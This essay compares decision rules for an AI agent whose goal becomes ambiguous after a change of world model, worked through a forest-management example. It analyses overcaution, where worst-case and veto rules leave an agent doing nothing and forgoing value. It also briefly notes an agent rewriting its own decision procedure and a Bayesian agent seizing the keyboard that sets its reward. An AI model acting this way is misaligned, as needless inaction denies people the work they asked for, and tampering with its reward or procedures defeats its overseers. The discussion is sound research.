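# Paralysis, status-quo bias and lost value when an AI agent acts cautiously on an ambiguous goal

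## Ambiguous goals and three cautious rules for acting on them

In decision theory, an artificial agent has a model of the world, which predicts the outcome of each available action, and a goal, which scores those outcomes. Designers state the goal in the model's terms. If the agent later adopts a better model, the old terms may have no exact counterparts in the new one, and the agent must restate its goal before it can plan. This restatement, called goal translation, can often be done in more than one defensible way. Each resulting version is a reading of the goal, and the best action can differ from one reading to another.

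Researchhave proposed several cautious rules for an agent with an ambiguous goal: choose the action with the best worst-case result across the possible readings, act only where all readings agree, or ask a person. Each rule lowers the risk that the agent does damage in pursuit of a goal nobody intended. Each also sacrifices some of the benefit that the designers built the agent to deliver, and can sacrifice all of it.

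### How one goal becomes several

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that knows classical physics and must keep a region of space at a given temperature. Its goal refers to temperature, which in turn refers to the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new model may not include them at all. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the agent's account of what exists. He rejects defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensor inputs, even though these remain available under any model. Builders care about changes in the environment, and a sensor signal is only a proxy that the agent might manipulate.

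De Blanc's own method works on small models with a finite number of hidden states. The utility function U assigns a number to each state of the old model, O₀. The agent looks for a map φ that takes each state of the new model, O₁, to a probability distribution over states of O₀. It can then score a new state by translating it back and applying the old numbers, so the translated goal is U∘φ. To find φ, the agent searches for a pair of maps, φ and one in the opposite direction, under which each model best simulates the other, both in how actions change the state and in what the sensors register. It measures the misfit as a sum of Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how badly one probability distribution approximates another.

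In the test case, an agent believes a corridor has four squares and wants to stand at the right end, then learns that there are five. The search found several local optima, which are maps between the old and new squares that no small adjustment improves. The best of ten runs matched the ends to the ends and split the new middle square almost evenly, 0.503 to 0.496, between the two old interior squares. The translated goal gives the right-hand square a utility of 1 and every other square 0.

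Most people would say the same, but de Blanc grants some plausibility to a second answer, which is to stop one step short of the right end because the corridor is longer than expected. In the old model, "the right end" and "three steps from the left end" were the same square, so a utility function that assigns numbers to squares cannot distinguish the two descriptions. In the new model they are different squares. The result is also tidy partly because of the choice of goal. If the agent had wanted the second square from the left, the same map would give the new middle square a utility of about one half, even though whether that square counts depends on what the goal means, and a designer might say that it counts fully or not at all.

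The same thing happens to everyday concepts. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, give the example of death, which people once defined as the heart stopping. The definition worked because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain occurred together. Transplant surgery separated them, and a police AI with the old definition would arrest the surgeons. In the AXRP episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong, who co-wrote that primer, adds that an old concept sometimes has one successor and sometimes several. For example, "temperature" now refers both to a quantity in physics and to the sensation of feeling hot or cold. Even a goal as precise as making diamonds can become ambiguous in this way. The LessWrong entry *ontology identification* imagines an agent that defines diamond by its carbon atoms and then discovers nuclear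 physics. The agent now has to decide whether carbon-14, which has the same chemistry but two extra neutrons, counts as carbon, and even a complete chemical and physical description of the atom doesn't settle that.

Past evidence often can't resolve the ambiguity either. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot whose designer wrote a reward function (a numerical score for behaviour) with grass and dirt in mind. The robot then encounters lava. The training map had no lava, so any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour there. The robot should therefore treat a reward that penalises lava and one that gives it no weight as equally likely, whichever the designer wrote down.

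*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives a theorem on when translation between models is safe. It applies to two agents whose models make identical predictions about some observables but explain them with different hidden variables. One agent can guarantee that its hidden variable is a function of the other's, whatever the other's model looks like, only if the variable meets two conditions. It must account for all the dependence between the separate observables, and each observable alone must be enough to determine it. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions, because any chunk of the gas is enough to determine it, and once it is known, one chunk provides no further information about another. A goal that refers to a loose bundle of correlated features has no such guarantee. The theorem also covers only the observables on which both models make the same predictions,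 whereas an agent usually changes its model because the new one predicts something better.

Researchers disagree about what kind of problem this is. Franklin and colleagues treat it as a relative of distribution shift, in which a machine-learning system meets data unlike its training data, and they recommend continual retraining. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that the problem is no longer statistical because the categories themselves change meaning, so that "helpfulness" becomes a different concept in a world full of AI-generated misinformation. The difference matters for what an agent can learn by itself. More data about a forest will improve the agent's estimates of everything in it, but won't show which of those things the owner meant. There is little to report on a general procedure for translation. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, presents natural latents as a first answer,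 and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists updating under a changing definition of the world's states as an open issue.

### The forest example and the expected-value rule

In an invented case for comparing the rules, an owner tells an agent to maximise "forest health". The agent's first model treated health as one quantity. Its new model has three separate quantities that used to rise and fall together, so the goal has three possible readings: total biomass (R1), species diversity (R2) and undisturbed soil (R3). The agent can thin the trees, plant new ones, or do nothing.

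Formally, a reading is a utility function uᵢ that gives each outcome in the new model a number. The score of action a under reading i is uᵢ(a), averaged over any uncertainty about the action's physical results. The agent's credence pᵢ is its probability that reading i is the intended one, and the credences sum to 1. The default action d (Nothing, in the forest) is what the agent does when no alternative passes its rule.

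| Action | R1 biomass (credence 0.49) | R2 diversity (credence 0.49) | R3 soil (credence 0.02) | Credence-weighted average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Thin | 10 | −2 | −1 | 3.90 | −2 |
| Plant | 6 | 5 | −1 | 5.37 | −1 |

The credences and the common scale in this table are both stipulations. If all three readings fit the old records equally well, the gap between R3's credence of 0.02 and the others' 0.49 must come from something else, such as a prior judgement about what forest owners usually mean. As for the scale, a theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern, which Levine sets out, shows that an agent whose preferences over gambles satisfy four consistency conditions behaves as if it maximised the average of some utility function. The preferences fix that function only up to its unit and zero point, so R1 and R2 alone do not determine how many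 points of biomass equal a point of diversity. In the table, a point is worth the same under every reading, and Nothing scores 0 under all of them.

Under the expected-value rule, the agent chooses the action with the highest credence-weighted average, Σᵢ pᵢuᵢ(a). For Plant the sum is 0.49 × 6 + 0.49 × 5 − 0.02 × 1 = 5.37. For Thin it is 4.90 − 0.98 − 0.02 = 3.90. The agent plants, although planting counts as harm under R3 and thinning scores higher under R1.

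Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that averaging over uncertain rewards gives the same plan as optimising their mean. Unless the forest agent can learn more about its goal before acting, it behaves exactly as if it were certain that the goal was 49 parts biomass, 49 parts diversity and 2 parts soil.

### The three cautious rules

Under **maximin**, the agent chooses the action whose lowest score is highest, which is the action a that maximises minᵢ uᵢ(a). Once a reading is on the list, its credence doesn't affect the choice. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, state the rule for a set of reward functions compatible with what a user has revealed, and contrast it with methods that need a prior probability over that set. In the forest example, the lowest scores are 0 for Nothing, −2 for Thin and −1 for Plant, so the agent does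 nothing.

For a plan with several steps, the agent can take the minimum over the whole plan or separately at each step. Suppose the agent thins one year and plants the next, and the scores for the two steps add up to 16, 3 and −2 under the three readings. Taking the worst reading for the whole plan gives −2. Taking the worst reading at each step gives −2 for thinning and −1 for planting, or −3 in all, which is lower than the total under any single reading. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried both versions and found the more conservative stepwise one substantially more robust in their small grid worlds. They suspected that this came from their approximate way of sampling possible rewards.

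**The veto rule** compares every action with the default, d. The agent may take action a only if uᵢ(a) ≥ uᵢ(d) for every reading i, and it takes d if no other action passes. Thin fails on R2 and R3. Plant fails only on R3, which has a credence of 0.02, but a single failure rules it out, so the agent again does nothing.

The economist Truman Bewley gave the rule its standard form for uncertainty about probabilities in *Knightian Decision Theory*. He dropped the assumption that a decision maker can rank every pair of options and added an assumption of inertia, under which the decision maker keeps the status quo unless they prefer an alternative. *Knightian decision theory and econometric inferences* (Bewley, 2011) gives a later version, in which the decision maker leaves the status quo only if the change raises the expected payoff under every probability distribution in a set. This is slightly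 stricter than the rule above, which allows ties.

*Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2009) defines both maximin and the veto rule over one set of probability distributions, with the utility function held fixed. The forest example instead has several utility functions and one view of the facts, but the comparisons have the same form. The paper calls a preference objectively rational if the decision maker can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince the decision maker that it is wrong. It represents the first by unanimity across the set (the veto rule) and the second by the minimum expected utility across the set (maximin). Unanimity leaves many pairs of options unranked, a condition known as incomplete preferences, so it needs a fallback. The paper compares this to a criminal court,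 which acquits when the prosecution cannot prove guilt.

Maximin and the veto rule agree in the forest example partly because the default is stipulated to score 0 under every reading. An action can then beat the default on maximin only if its own lowest score is above 0, so it scores higher than the default under every reading and also passes the veto test. If the default's scores are not all 0, the two rules can disagree. For example, adding 20 to all three soil scores switches the maximin choice to Plant but doesn't change the expected-value or veto choices.

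Under **Deference**, the agent takes an action if it is best under every reading. Otherwise the agent asks a person which reading is right, takes the default while it waits, and then does whatever is best under the confirmed reading. In the forest, Thin is best under R1, Plant under R2 and Nothing under R3, so the agent asks, and any of the three actions may follow.

The agent can ask something narrower than "what did you mean?" Regan and Boutilier ask whether the reward for a particular action in a particular state is at least some amount, and each yes-or-no answer narrows the set of possible rewards. The LessWrong entry favours asking the programmers over optimising a probabilistic mix of possible matches, especially when the matches call for different strategies. It also notes that "programmer" is itself a concept in the agent's model, so a change of model may leave the agent unsure whom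 to ask.

Designers can combine the rules. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) defines an agent that plans for the worst case among its most probable world models and sometimes lets a mentor decide. The agent considers enough models to cover, say, 95% of its belief. It is uncertain about how the world works, but its reward is taken as given.

### What caution can lose

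Given the same table, one rule results in a planted forest, two result in an untouched one, and deference leads the agent to ask a question. Several kinds of loss, which are easily confused, underlie this difference.

The plainest failure is inaction, where the agent could do useful things but does none of them. Ordinary readings of the goal can cause this, and opposed readings guarantee it. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, put such a case to Armstrong: on one reading a person always wants a high bank balance, and on another the person wants a low one after a certain date. After that date, nothing is good on both readings, so neither maximin nor the veto rule will ever move the agent off a default that scores zero on both. Armstrong replied that an agent should ignore a reversal for which it has no evidence, but conceded that conservative ways of combining values do not really work when the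 values are strictly antagonistic.

Forgone benefit is the value an agent leaves unrealized, and it can be large even when the agent acts. If the forest agent had a fourth option, Fence, that scored 1 under every reading, maximin and the veto rule would both choose it instead of Nothing. The agent would still give up 4.37 of the 5.37 points that planting offered on average. The size of the loss also depends on which reading is true. Regret, the gap under one reading between the best available action and the chosen one, is 10 for Nothing if the owner meant biomass, 5 if the owner meant diversity, and 0 if the owner meant soil. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their own planner has the same limitation, since a robot that avoids unfamiliar terrain because it might be lava will also avoid "a giant pot of gold".

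The veto rule's result also depends on the default. No two of the original three actions are ranked the same way under every reading, so the rule would keep whichever of them the designer had made the default, including Thin or Plant, and the readings would not affect the choice.

The last kind of loss is that the cautious rule itself may be abandoned. A rival developer whose agent plants can offer forest owners an average of 5.37 points, compared with 0 from the cautious agent, and the cautious developer may decide to match it. An agent that can modify its own decision procedure can make the same comparison. Replacing maximin looks like a gain of 5.37 points if the agent judges the change by its credence-weighted average, but a loss of 1 point if it judges by the worst reading of the goal.

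## The case for guarding against the worst reading

An agent that leaves the forest alone gives up 5.37 points on the credence-weighted average. Defenders of worst-case rules distrust that average. They argue that searching for high scores tends to select actions whose scores are wrong, and that the credences may be unfounded.

### What a strong optimiser finds

An agent that picks the action with the highest estimated score tends to pick one whose estimate is too high. Suppose every action is really worth 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate then averages about 1.5 among 10 actions, 2.5 among 100 and 3.2 among 1,000, and all of it is error. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse, and it gets worse as the agent considers more actions.

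A wide search also turns up actions that score very differently under different readings of the goal. Suppose the forest agent considers thousands of further schemes and finds Plantation, which replaces the whole forest with one fast-growing species. It scores 1,000 for biomass, −900 for diversity and −50 for soil. Its average is 490 − 441 − 1 = 48, so the expected-value rule ranks it above Plant. But this result depends on two credences that nobody measured, and moving three percentage points from biomass to diversity lowers the average from 48 to −9.

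Maximin rejects Plantation and also guarantees a minimum score. If the intended reading is on the agent's list, the chosen action scores at least maxₐ minᵢ uᵢ(a) under that reading, which is never below the default's lowest score. A wider search can raise this minimum but can't lower it. The expected-value rule gives no such guarantee, and under it a wider search lowered the forest agent's worst case from −1 to −900. Maximin gives no protection against a reading missing from the list, and little against an error that all the readings share.

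### Uncertainty that supports no credences

Economists have long complained about unmeasured credences. In *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, Gilboa and Marinacci (2011) describe a couple who are both 70, both smoke, and have the same cholesterol and blood pressure. Five online calculators put the man's ten-year risk of heart disease between 25% and 53%, and the woman's between 11% and 27%. Heart disease offers many past cases from which to estimate risk, while most hard decisions offer far fewer.

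The standard Bayesian advice is to adopt some probabilities anyway, because only then will one's choices satisfy a set of compelling axioms. Gilboa and Marinacci object that the axioms don't identify which probabilities to adopt. If there were good reasons for one set, other people would accept those reasons too. Without such reasons the choice is arbitrary, and Gilboa and Marinacci doubt that it is rational to base important decisions on it. They want a theory that lets an agent say "I don't know".

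The forest credences are open to this objection. Biomass and diversity each have 0.49 because the example treats them alike. If the designer had listed two kinds of diversity, the number of species and how evenly they are spread, treating all three alike would have given biomass a credence of about a third.

In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) developed a decision rule for an agent in this position. They start from Daniel Ellsberg's thought experiment, in which urn A contains 50 black and 50 red balls and urn B contains 100 balls in an unknown mix of the two colours. Correctly betting on the colour of a drawn ball pays $100. People are often indifferent between the colours but prefer to bet on urn A. No single probability for urn B fits these preferences, because black and red would each need a probability below one half, and the two must sum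 to one. Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that people know too little about urn B to form one prior, so they consider a set of priors and judge each bet by its lowest expected utility. If the set includes every possible mix, the lowest expected payoff is $0 for a bet on urn B and $50 for a bet on urn A.

In general, the value of an act f is

J(f) = min over P in C of ∫ u(f) dP,

where f assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world, u is a utility function, and C is a closed, convex set of probability distributions over the states. The theorem identifies the preferences that fit this formula. Most of its conditions are the usual ones, such as transitivity, but it weakens the independence axiom. That axiom requires that mixing two acts with any third act, in the same proportions, never reverses their ranking. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third act has the same result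 in every state, because other mixtures can work as a hedge. For example, someone who tosses a fair coin to choose between black and red in urn B has exactly an even chance of winning, whatever the urn contains. They add an axiom of uncertainty aversion: if two acts are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.

The formula applies to an ambiguous goal if the intended reading is treated as the unknown state. C is then a set of credence assignments p, and the agent chooses the action a that maximises the minimum over C of Σᵢ pᵢuᵢ(a). This is the expected-value rule if C contains a single assignment, and maximin if C contains every assignment. Many choices of C lie between these two. Suppose the forest agent, choosing among its original three actions, caps its credence in soil at q but allows any split of the rest between biomass and diversity. The lowest average for Plant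 is 5 − 6q, so the agent plants as long as q is less than five-sixths.

A worst-case rule therefore need not cause paralysis. But the theorem derives C from existing preferences, whereas the designer of a new agent must choose C. The boundary of C can also be criticized as arbitrary, though drawing it too wide at least errs on the side of caution. Gilboa and Marinacci themselves describe the rule's picture of decision-making as "rather intuitive, if extreme".

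### A pessimistic agent and its mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, by Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, has the most to offer on what a worst-case agent can achieve over time. Cohen and Hutter cite an experiment from 2003 in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Their own agent, which considers only its more probable world models, works as follows:

1. The agent has a countable class of world models, each of which predicts observations and rewards from the whole history so far. It gives every model a positive prior probability and updates by Bayes' rule.
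2. It ranks the models by their current probability and takes them from the top until the total exceeds a threshold, β. With four models at 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02 and a β of 0.95, it keeps the first three.
3. For each policy π, it calculates the expected discounted reward under every model it kept, and notes the lowest. It prefers the policy for which this lowest value is highest.
4. It then draws one world model and one model of its mentor at random, according to its beliefs, and calculates what the mentor would earn in that world. If the answer beats its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero, the mentor chooses the action.

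Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent's own policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's, and the probability of consulting the mentor falls to zero. This is because any model that stays probable must eventually predict the results of the agent's actions accurately, so the gap between the worst-case value and the true value closes.

Their safety theorem covers any event E that has not yet happened, including events the designers never described or even thought of. With probability at least 1 − (1 − β)/(c_E·w(μ)), the agent will never be the one to make E happen for the first time. Here w(μ) is the prior probability of the true model μ, and c_E is a positive constant that depends on E. The proof uses a twin of the true model that makes identical predictions until E happens, after which the reward is zero forever. Before E, the twin fits the data exactly as well as the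 true model does, so the agent can't rule it out. If β is high enough to keep the twin among the models the agent considers, any policy that would now cause E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent will choose something else or hand over to the mentor.

However, the guarantee requires extreme pessimism. The quantity c_E·w(μ) is the twin's prior probability. If that is one in a million, a 99% guarantee needs a β of 0.99999999. With a β of 0.95, the theorem gives no guarantee about any event whose twin has a prior below 5%. The proof also doesn't depend on E being bad, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent will leave unprecedented cures to its mentor as well as unprecedented disasters.

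The agent does more than imitate its mentor, though. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose heads or tails, and the agent receives a reward of 1 for heads and ½ for tails. The mentor averages ¾. The agent's long-run share of heads stays above one half whatever β is, although Cohen and Hutter had wondered whether a β close to 1 would make the agent indistinguishable from the mentor. Because the mentor takes both actions, the agent is free to favour the better one. As β approaches 1, the agent almost certainly never takes an action that the mentor would never take.

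These results assume that the agent's class of world models contains the true one and that its class of mentor models contains the mentor's policy. The safety theorem also requires the class of world models to contain the twins. The agent must consider a reward of zero possible but never actually receive one. In rich environments nobody could compute the agent's beliefs, and the performance results hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent takes to approach it. Engineers who train agents on fixed datasets use a more practical form of pessimism, which lowers the estimated value of actions that the data covers poorly.

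### When the uncertainty is about the goal

Cohen and Hutter's agent observes a reward at every step, which eventually lets it rule out the wrong models. An agent with a translated goal may get no such feedback. More data about the forest won't reveal which reading the owner meant, so the lowest score can stay low indefinitely, and there is no guarantee that the agent will catch up with its mentor. Watching the mentor plant trees wouldn't help either, because in this design the agent uses the mentor's actions only to predict the mentor.

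The safety theorem doesn't carry over automatically either, because it depends on the class containing a twin for every event in question. The forest agent's list has no reading in which everything else becomes worthless once, for example, somebody dams the stream. Adding such a reading for every possible novelty would restore the protection, but the agent would then leave every novelty to someone else.

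Cohen and Hutter come closest to discussing an ambiguous goal in an informal appendix. In their example, human operators judge an agent's work and type a number into a keyboard as its reward. In one model, the reward is the typed number, and in another, it is the operators' satisfaction. An ordinary Bayesian agent has a reason to seize the keyboard, if only to find out which model is right. The pessimistic agent, if β is large enough to keep both models, judges that plan by the satisfaction model, under which it scores badly. Pleasing the operators scores well under both models, because satisfied operators type high numbers.

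Maximin works best in cases like this, where the readings disagree wildly about an extreme action but an ordinary action is good under all of them. Cohen and Hutter don't regard the matter as settled, and they recommend demanding more rigour from reassuring arguments than from worrying ones.

### Infra-Bayesianism

The assumption that the truth lies in the agent's model class is the hardest one to defend. The real world contains the agent and others at least as complex, and no model that fits inside the agent can describe all of that exactly. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for this situation. As Kosoy explained on AXRP, a hypothesis in this framework describes some property of the world and leaves the rest open. For an endless sequence of bits, one hypothesis might be that every even-numbered bit is 0. Formally, this hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions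 that make the even bits 0, whatever they predict about the odd ones. A Bayesian could average over that set, but the average would make definite predictions about the odd bits, and those could be badly wrong.

The agent has a prior ζ over hypotheses and values a policy at

Σₕ ζ(h) · min over P in h of E_P[U],

where U is its utility. It takes the minimum inside each hypothesis and an ordinary average across them.

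Kosoy uses this structure to answer the complaint that worst-case reasoning is absurdly pessimistic. A person might have a stroke in the next few seconds, for example, but nobody plans their day around it. Kosoy replies that one of the agent's hypotheses can limit the chance of a stroke, and that the agent can learn this hypothesis and plan accordingly. The agent assumes the worst only about what it can't learn. It can learn a coin's fixed bias from past tosses, but if something may reset the bias before every toss, past tosses are no guide and the agent prepares for the worst. A hypothesis on which every action leads to ruin doesn't affect the agent's choice, because it adds the same amount to the value of each action.

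In the forest example, an agent could assign a probability of 0.98 to "biomass or diversity, with no way of weighing them" and 0.02 to soil. Planting is then worth 0.98 × 5 − 0.02 × 1 = 4.88, so the agent plants. But someone had to decide to give the soil reading its own probability while scoring the other two together by their minimum. If all three readings had been scored by their minimum, the agent would have done nothing.

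Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working agent of this type, for simple repeated choices between options. When they gave it a single precise hypothesis set, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent. They then offered it two slot-machine arms whose chances of paying out could change at every step, within 0.3 to 0.7 for the first arm and 0.4 to 0.8 for the second. The agent always pulled the second arm, which guarantees an average payout of at least 0.4. Its regret can't exceed 0.3 per pull, compared with 0.5 for an agent that always pulls the first arm. The classical agents had priors concentrated on extreme cases, and the researchers acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

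Their trap experiment is more informative. One arm gives a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the 70% arm also has a small chance of losing the agent 1,000 points. A safe world has no such penalty. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned probabilities to which arm was better, but not to whether the world was risky. The results below compare it with a Bayesian agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward.

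| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Its prior that the world is risky | Catastrophe rate | Median total regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The worst-case agent did no better than a Bayesian agent with an accurate prior, but much better than one with a badly wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was 39.6, which was 99 times the Bayesian agent's. Each pull of the wrong arm in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret, so 39.6 is equivalent to 99 wrong pulls.

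These results support the defenders' main claim, that worst-case rules protect an agent whose credences are far off. They also qualify Kosoy's reply. An agent could estimate from experience across many worlds whether a world is risky, but the experiment placed that question in the part of the agent's beliefs where the worst case governs. As a result, the agent did worse in almost every safe world. Aryal and colleagues also note that their agent handles only small sets of hypotheses and that its regret bounds still grow in proportion to time, and they leave decisions with several steps to future work.

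### Applying the framework to uncertain values

Infra-Bayesian updating needs a fixed utility function. When an observation rules out some possible histories, the agent keeps a record of the utility it would have received in them, so that a plan it made in advance still looks best afterwards. An agent that doesn't know its goal has to treat the goal as another unknown fact about the world, and researchers disagree about how well this works.

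Such an agent can still gain from learning what people want, despite the worry that it would see no point because it expects the worst reading to be true regardless. Suppose one action scores 5 under the first of two readings and −5 under the second, another action scores the reverse, and doing nothing scores 0. Asking then raises the worst case from 0 to 5. The forest example partly supports the worry, because the gain there is small. If asking is free, an agent that asks and then takes the best action scores 10, 5 and 0 under the three readings. With the 0.98 and 0.02 split, that is worth 4.90, only 0.02 more than planting straight away. An expected-value agent with the original credences would gain 1.98 by asking.

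Another dispute is about whether people could check what the agent has learned. Critics point out that the utility function that leads to good behaviour depends on the decision rule, so the right utilities for an agent that reasons from the worst case might look strange to a human reviewer. Others reply that an agent that has learned people's preferences over gambles as well as outcomes must have a utility function that matches theirs, apart from its unit and zero point. Both can be right, since the utility function that matches people's preferences may not be the one that produces good behaviour under maximin.

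Stuart Armstrong questions whether keeping later plans consistent with earlier ones is worth so much trouble. The strongest arguments for consistency involve an agent that loses money by returning to roughly where it started, but an agent whose concepts have permanently changed may never return. Kosoy sees no reason to accept a weaker requirement when the framework already meets the stronger one.

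### A veto for every part of the value model

Steven Byrnes, who studies how a brain-like artificial general intelligence might work, proposes a form of caution that doesn't require listing the possible readings of a goal. In his account of the brain, a plan is a combination of familiar pieces, each with a stored prediction of reward. The combination is usually new, so the brain must judge its appeal from the pieces. An AI's designer could have it take the maximum of the predictions, which would make a plan attractive if any piece was, or the mean, which would balance them. Byrnes suggests the minimum, so that one piece with a bad association is enough to rule out the whole plan. For example, if the AI thought of filling the universe with matter arranged to feel pleasure, the plan would fit some of its values but conflict with others, and the AI would reject it because of the conflict.

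The proposal protects against a novel plan only if the plan conflicts with an intuition the AI already has. It can also block plans that are good under every reading. For example, surgery includes cutting a person open, and under a strict minimum the patient's recovery can't make up for that. Byrnes describes the idea as vague and incomplete, and notes that a badly set threshold could leave the AI unable to do anything. Doing nothing has to be acceptable automatically, or the AI would have no option left when every plan is vetoed. Byrnes agrees that freezing whenever all the options look bad is a poor strategy for people and would eventually be a poor one for AI too. The argument for freezing is that designers can't yet trust the AI's other motives.

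## The case for weighing readings by their probability

Other decision theorists think the forest agent should plant, because the soil reading has a credence of only 0.02 and planting is good under both of the likelier readings. They grant that credences can be wrong and that some mistakes are too harmful to risk, but they think the agent should account for this within the expected-value calculation, by revising its credences or giving those mistakes worse scores. In their view, an agent that ignores probability discards something it knows.

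In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) defend averaging for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. They argue that people should handle uncertainty by the same rule whatever it is about. The 1,000th digit of π is fixed, but someone who hasn't worked it out should still pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the digit is 7. By the same reasoning, an agent that averages over what might happen to the trees should also average over what the owner might have meant. MacAskill and colleagues assume that the person has usable credences, and they allow that one might argue for maximin when a person has no clue what credences to assign.

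### Harsanyi's objections to maximin

In *A Theory of Justice*, the philosopher John Rawls argued that people who didn't know what place they would have in society would use maximin to choose its institutions. The economist John Harsanyi replied in a review, *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975). He gave the example of a New Yorker who can take a dull, badly paid job at home or an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst outcome of staying is a poor job, and the worst outcome of going is death in a plane crash. Maximin compares only the worst outcomes, so it requires the New York job, however unlikely the crash and however much better the Chicago job.

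Harsanyi argues that a rational rule gives a bad outcome less weight as it becomes less likely. Maximin gives it full weight at any probability above zero, so he concludes that maximin is irrational. He calls the missing property continuity. The forest agent has the same fault, since the soil reading blocks planting at a credence of 0.02 and would still block it at one in a billion. Harsanyi adds that maximin leads to sensible choices only where averaging leads to much the same choices.

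Rawls answered that maximin was meant for the basic structure of society, not for small decisions such as how a doctor should treat patients. Harsanyi replied that the counterexamples work at any scale, and asked at what number of people moral principles were supposed to change. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that they disagreed about moral ideals and that neither had made a technical error. This matters for AI because the worst-off member of a society is a person with a claim of their own, while a reading the owner never meant has no claim on the agent, so the forest decision is closer to the Chicago flight than to Rawls's choice of institutions.

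### The credences behind a cautious choice

Harsanyi's second objection is that people's choices imply probabilities even if they refuse to state them. Someone offered either $100 if a candidate wins an election or $100 if the candidate loses has reason to choose the first only if they think the candidate's chance of winning is at least one half. Similarly, someone who follows maximin acts as if the worst possibility were certain or nearly certain, and is responsible for that estimate.

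The forest agent's choice of Nothing implies a minimum credence in soil, which we can calculate. Let q be that credence, and divide the rest equally between biomass and diversity. Plant then averages 5.5(1 − q) − q, or 5.5 − 6.5q. Thin averages 4 − 5q, and Nothing averages 0. Nothing is the best choice only if q is at least 5.5/6.5, or about 0.85, but the agent's actual credence is 0.02. Dividing the rest differently barely lowers this threshold, because no division makes Nothing best while q is below five-sixths.

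Abram Demski explains the general theorem behind this calculation in *Complete Class* (2018). A choice is admissible if no alternative is at least as good in every possible state and better in at least one. With finitely many states and actions, every admissible choice has the highest average score for some assignment of probabilities to the states. The proof plots each option as a point whose coordinates are its scores in the different states. Choosing between options at random fills in the space between the points, producing a convex set. A flat surface separates this set from the region of points that would improve on the admissible choice, and the tilt of the surface gives the probabilities.

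The coin tosses are essential. Suppose three options score (1, 10), (10, 1) and (2, 2) in two states. Without randomising, a maximin agent chooses (2, 2), although no probabilities for the two states give that option the highest expected score. A fair coin toss between the other two options averages 5.5 in each state.

*What finite additivity can add to decision theory* contains a related theorem for maximin. If scores have an upper limit and the agent can randomise, every maximin choice also maximises the expected score under a "least favourable" prior. A maximin agent therefore acts like an expected-value agent with unusually pessimistic credences.

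Even so, choosing Nothing is not irrational in itself. It is admissible because every other action is worse for the soil. Demski also points out that the mathematics is the same if the states are people, and the weights then measure each person's influence, not belief. A designer could defend 0.85 as the degree of protection that soil deserves.

Weights that change from one decision to the next are harder to defend. Suppose the agent turns down Plant, and later turns down a second scheme that scores 6, −1 and 5 under the three readings. The first refusal is optimal only with a credence of at least five-sixths in soil, and the second only with at least five-sixths in diversity, so no single set of credences supports both. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms permit this pattern, so it doesn't settle the dispute by itself. But if scores can be added across schemes, the two together score 12, 4 and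 4, and the agent has refused a gain under every reading. It would have accepted both schemes if it had applied maximin to the two as a single plan.

### Soares on where caution belongs

In *Knightian uncertainty* (2014), the AI safety researcher Nate Soares argues against the rule of maximising the lowest expected utility over a set of priors. His first premise is that the rule doesn't reliably prevent reckless gambles. In his Game of Drawers, a player must open drawer A or drawer B of a box without knowing which of two boxes it is.

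| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of gaining $99,300 (average gain $3) | Gain $2 |
| Box 2 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of gaining $99,500 (average gain $5) | Gain $10 |

A player who assumes the worst about the box, but takes the odds inside each drawer as given, compares an expected $3 from drawer A with $2 from drawer B. They open drawer A and lose $1,000 99% of the time. A player who thinks the boxes are equally likely expects $4 from drawer A and $6 from drawer B, so they open drawer B. The forest agent could make the same mistake as the first player, because it assumes the worst about the goal but averages over the physical results of its actions. It might accept a scheme that will probably kill the forest if the unlikely success scores high enough under every reading of the goal.

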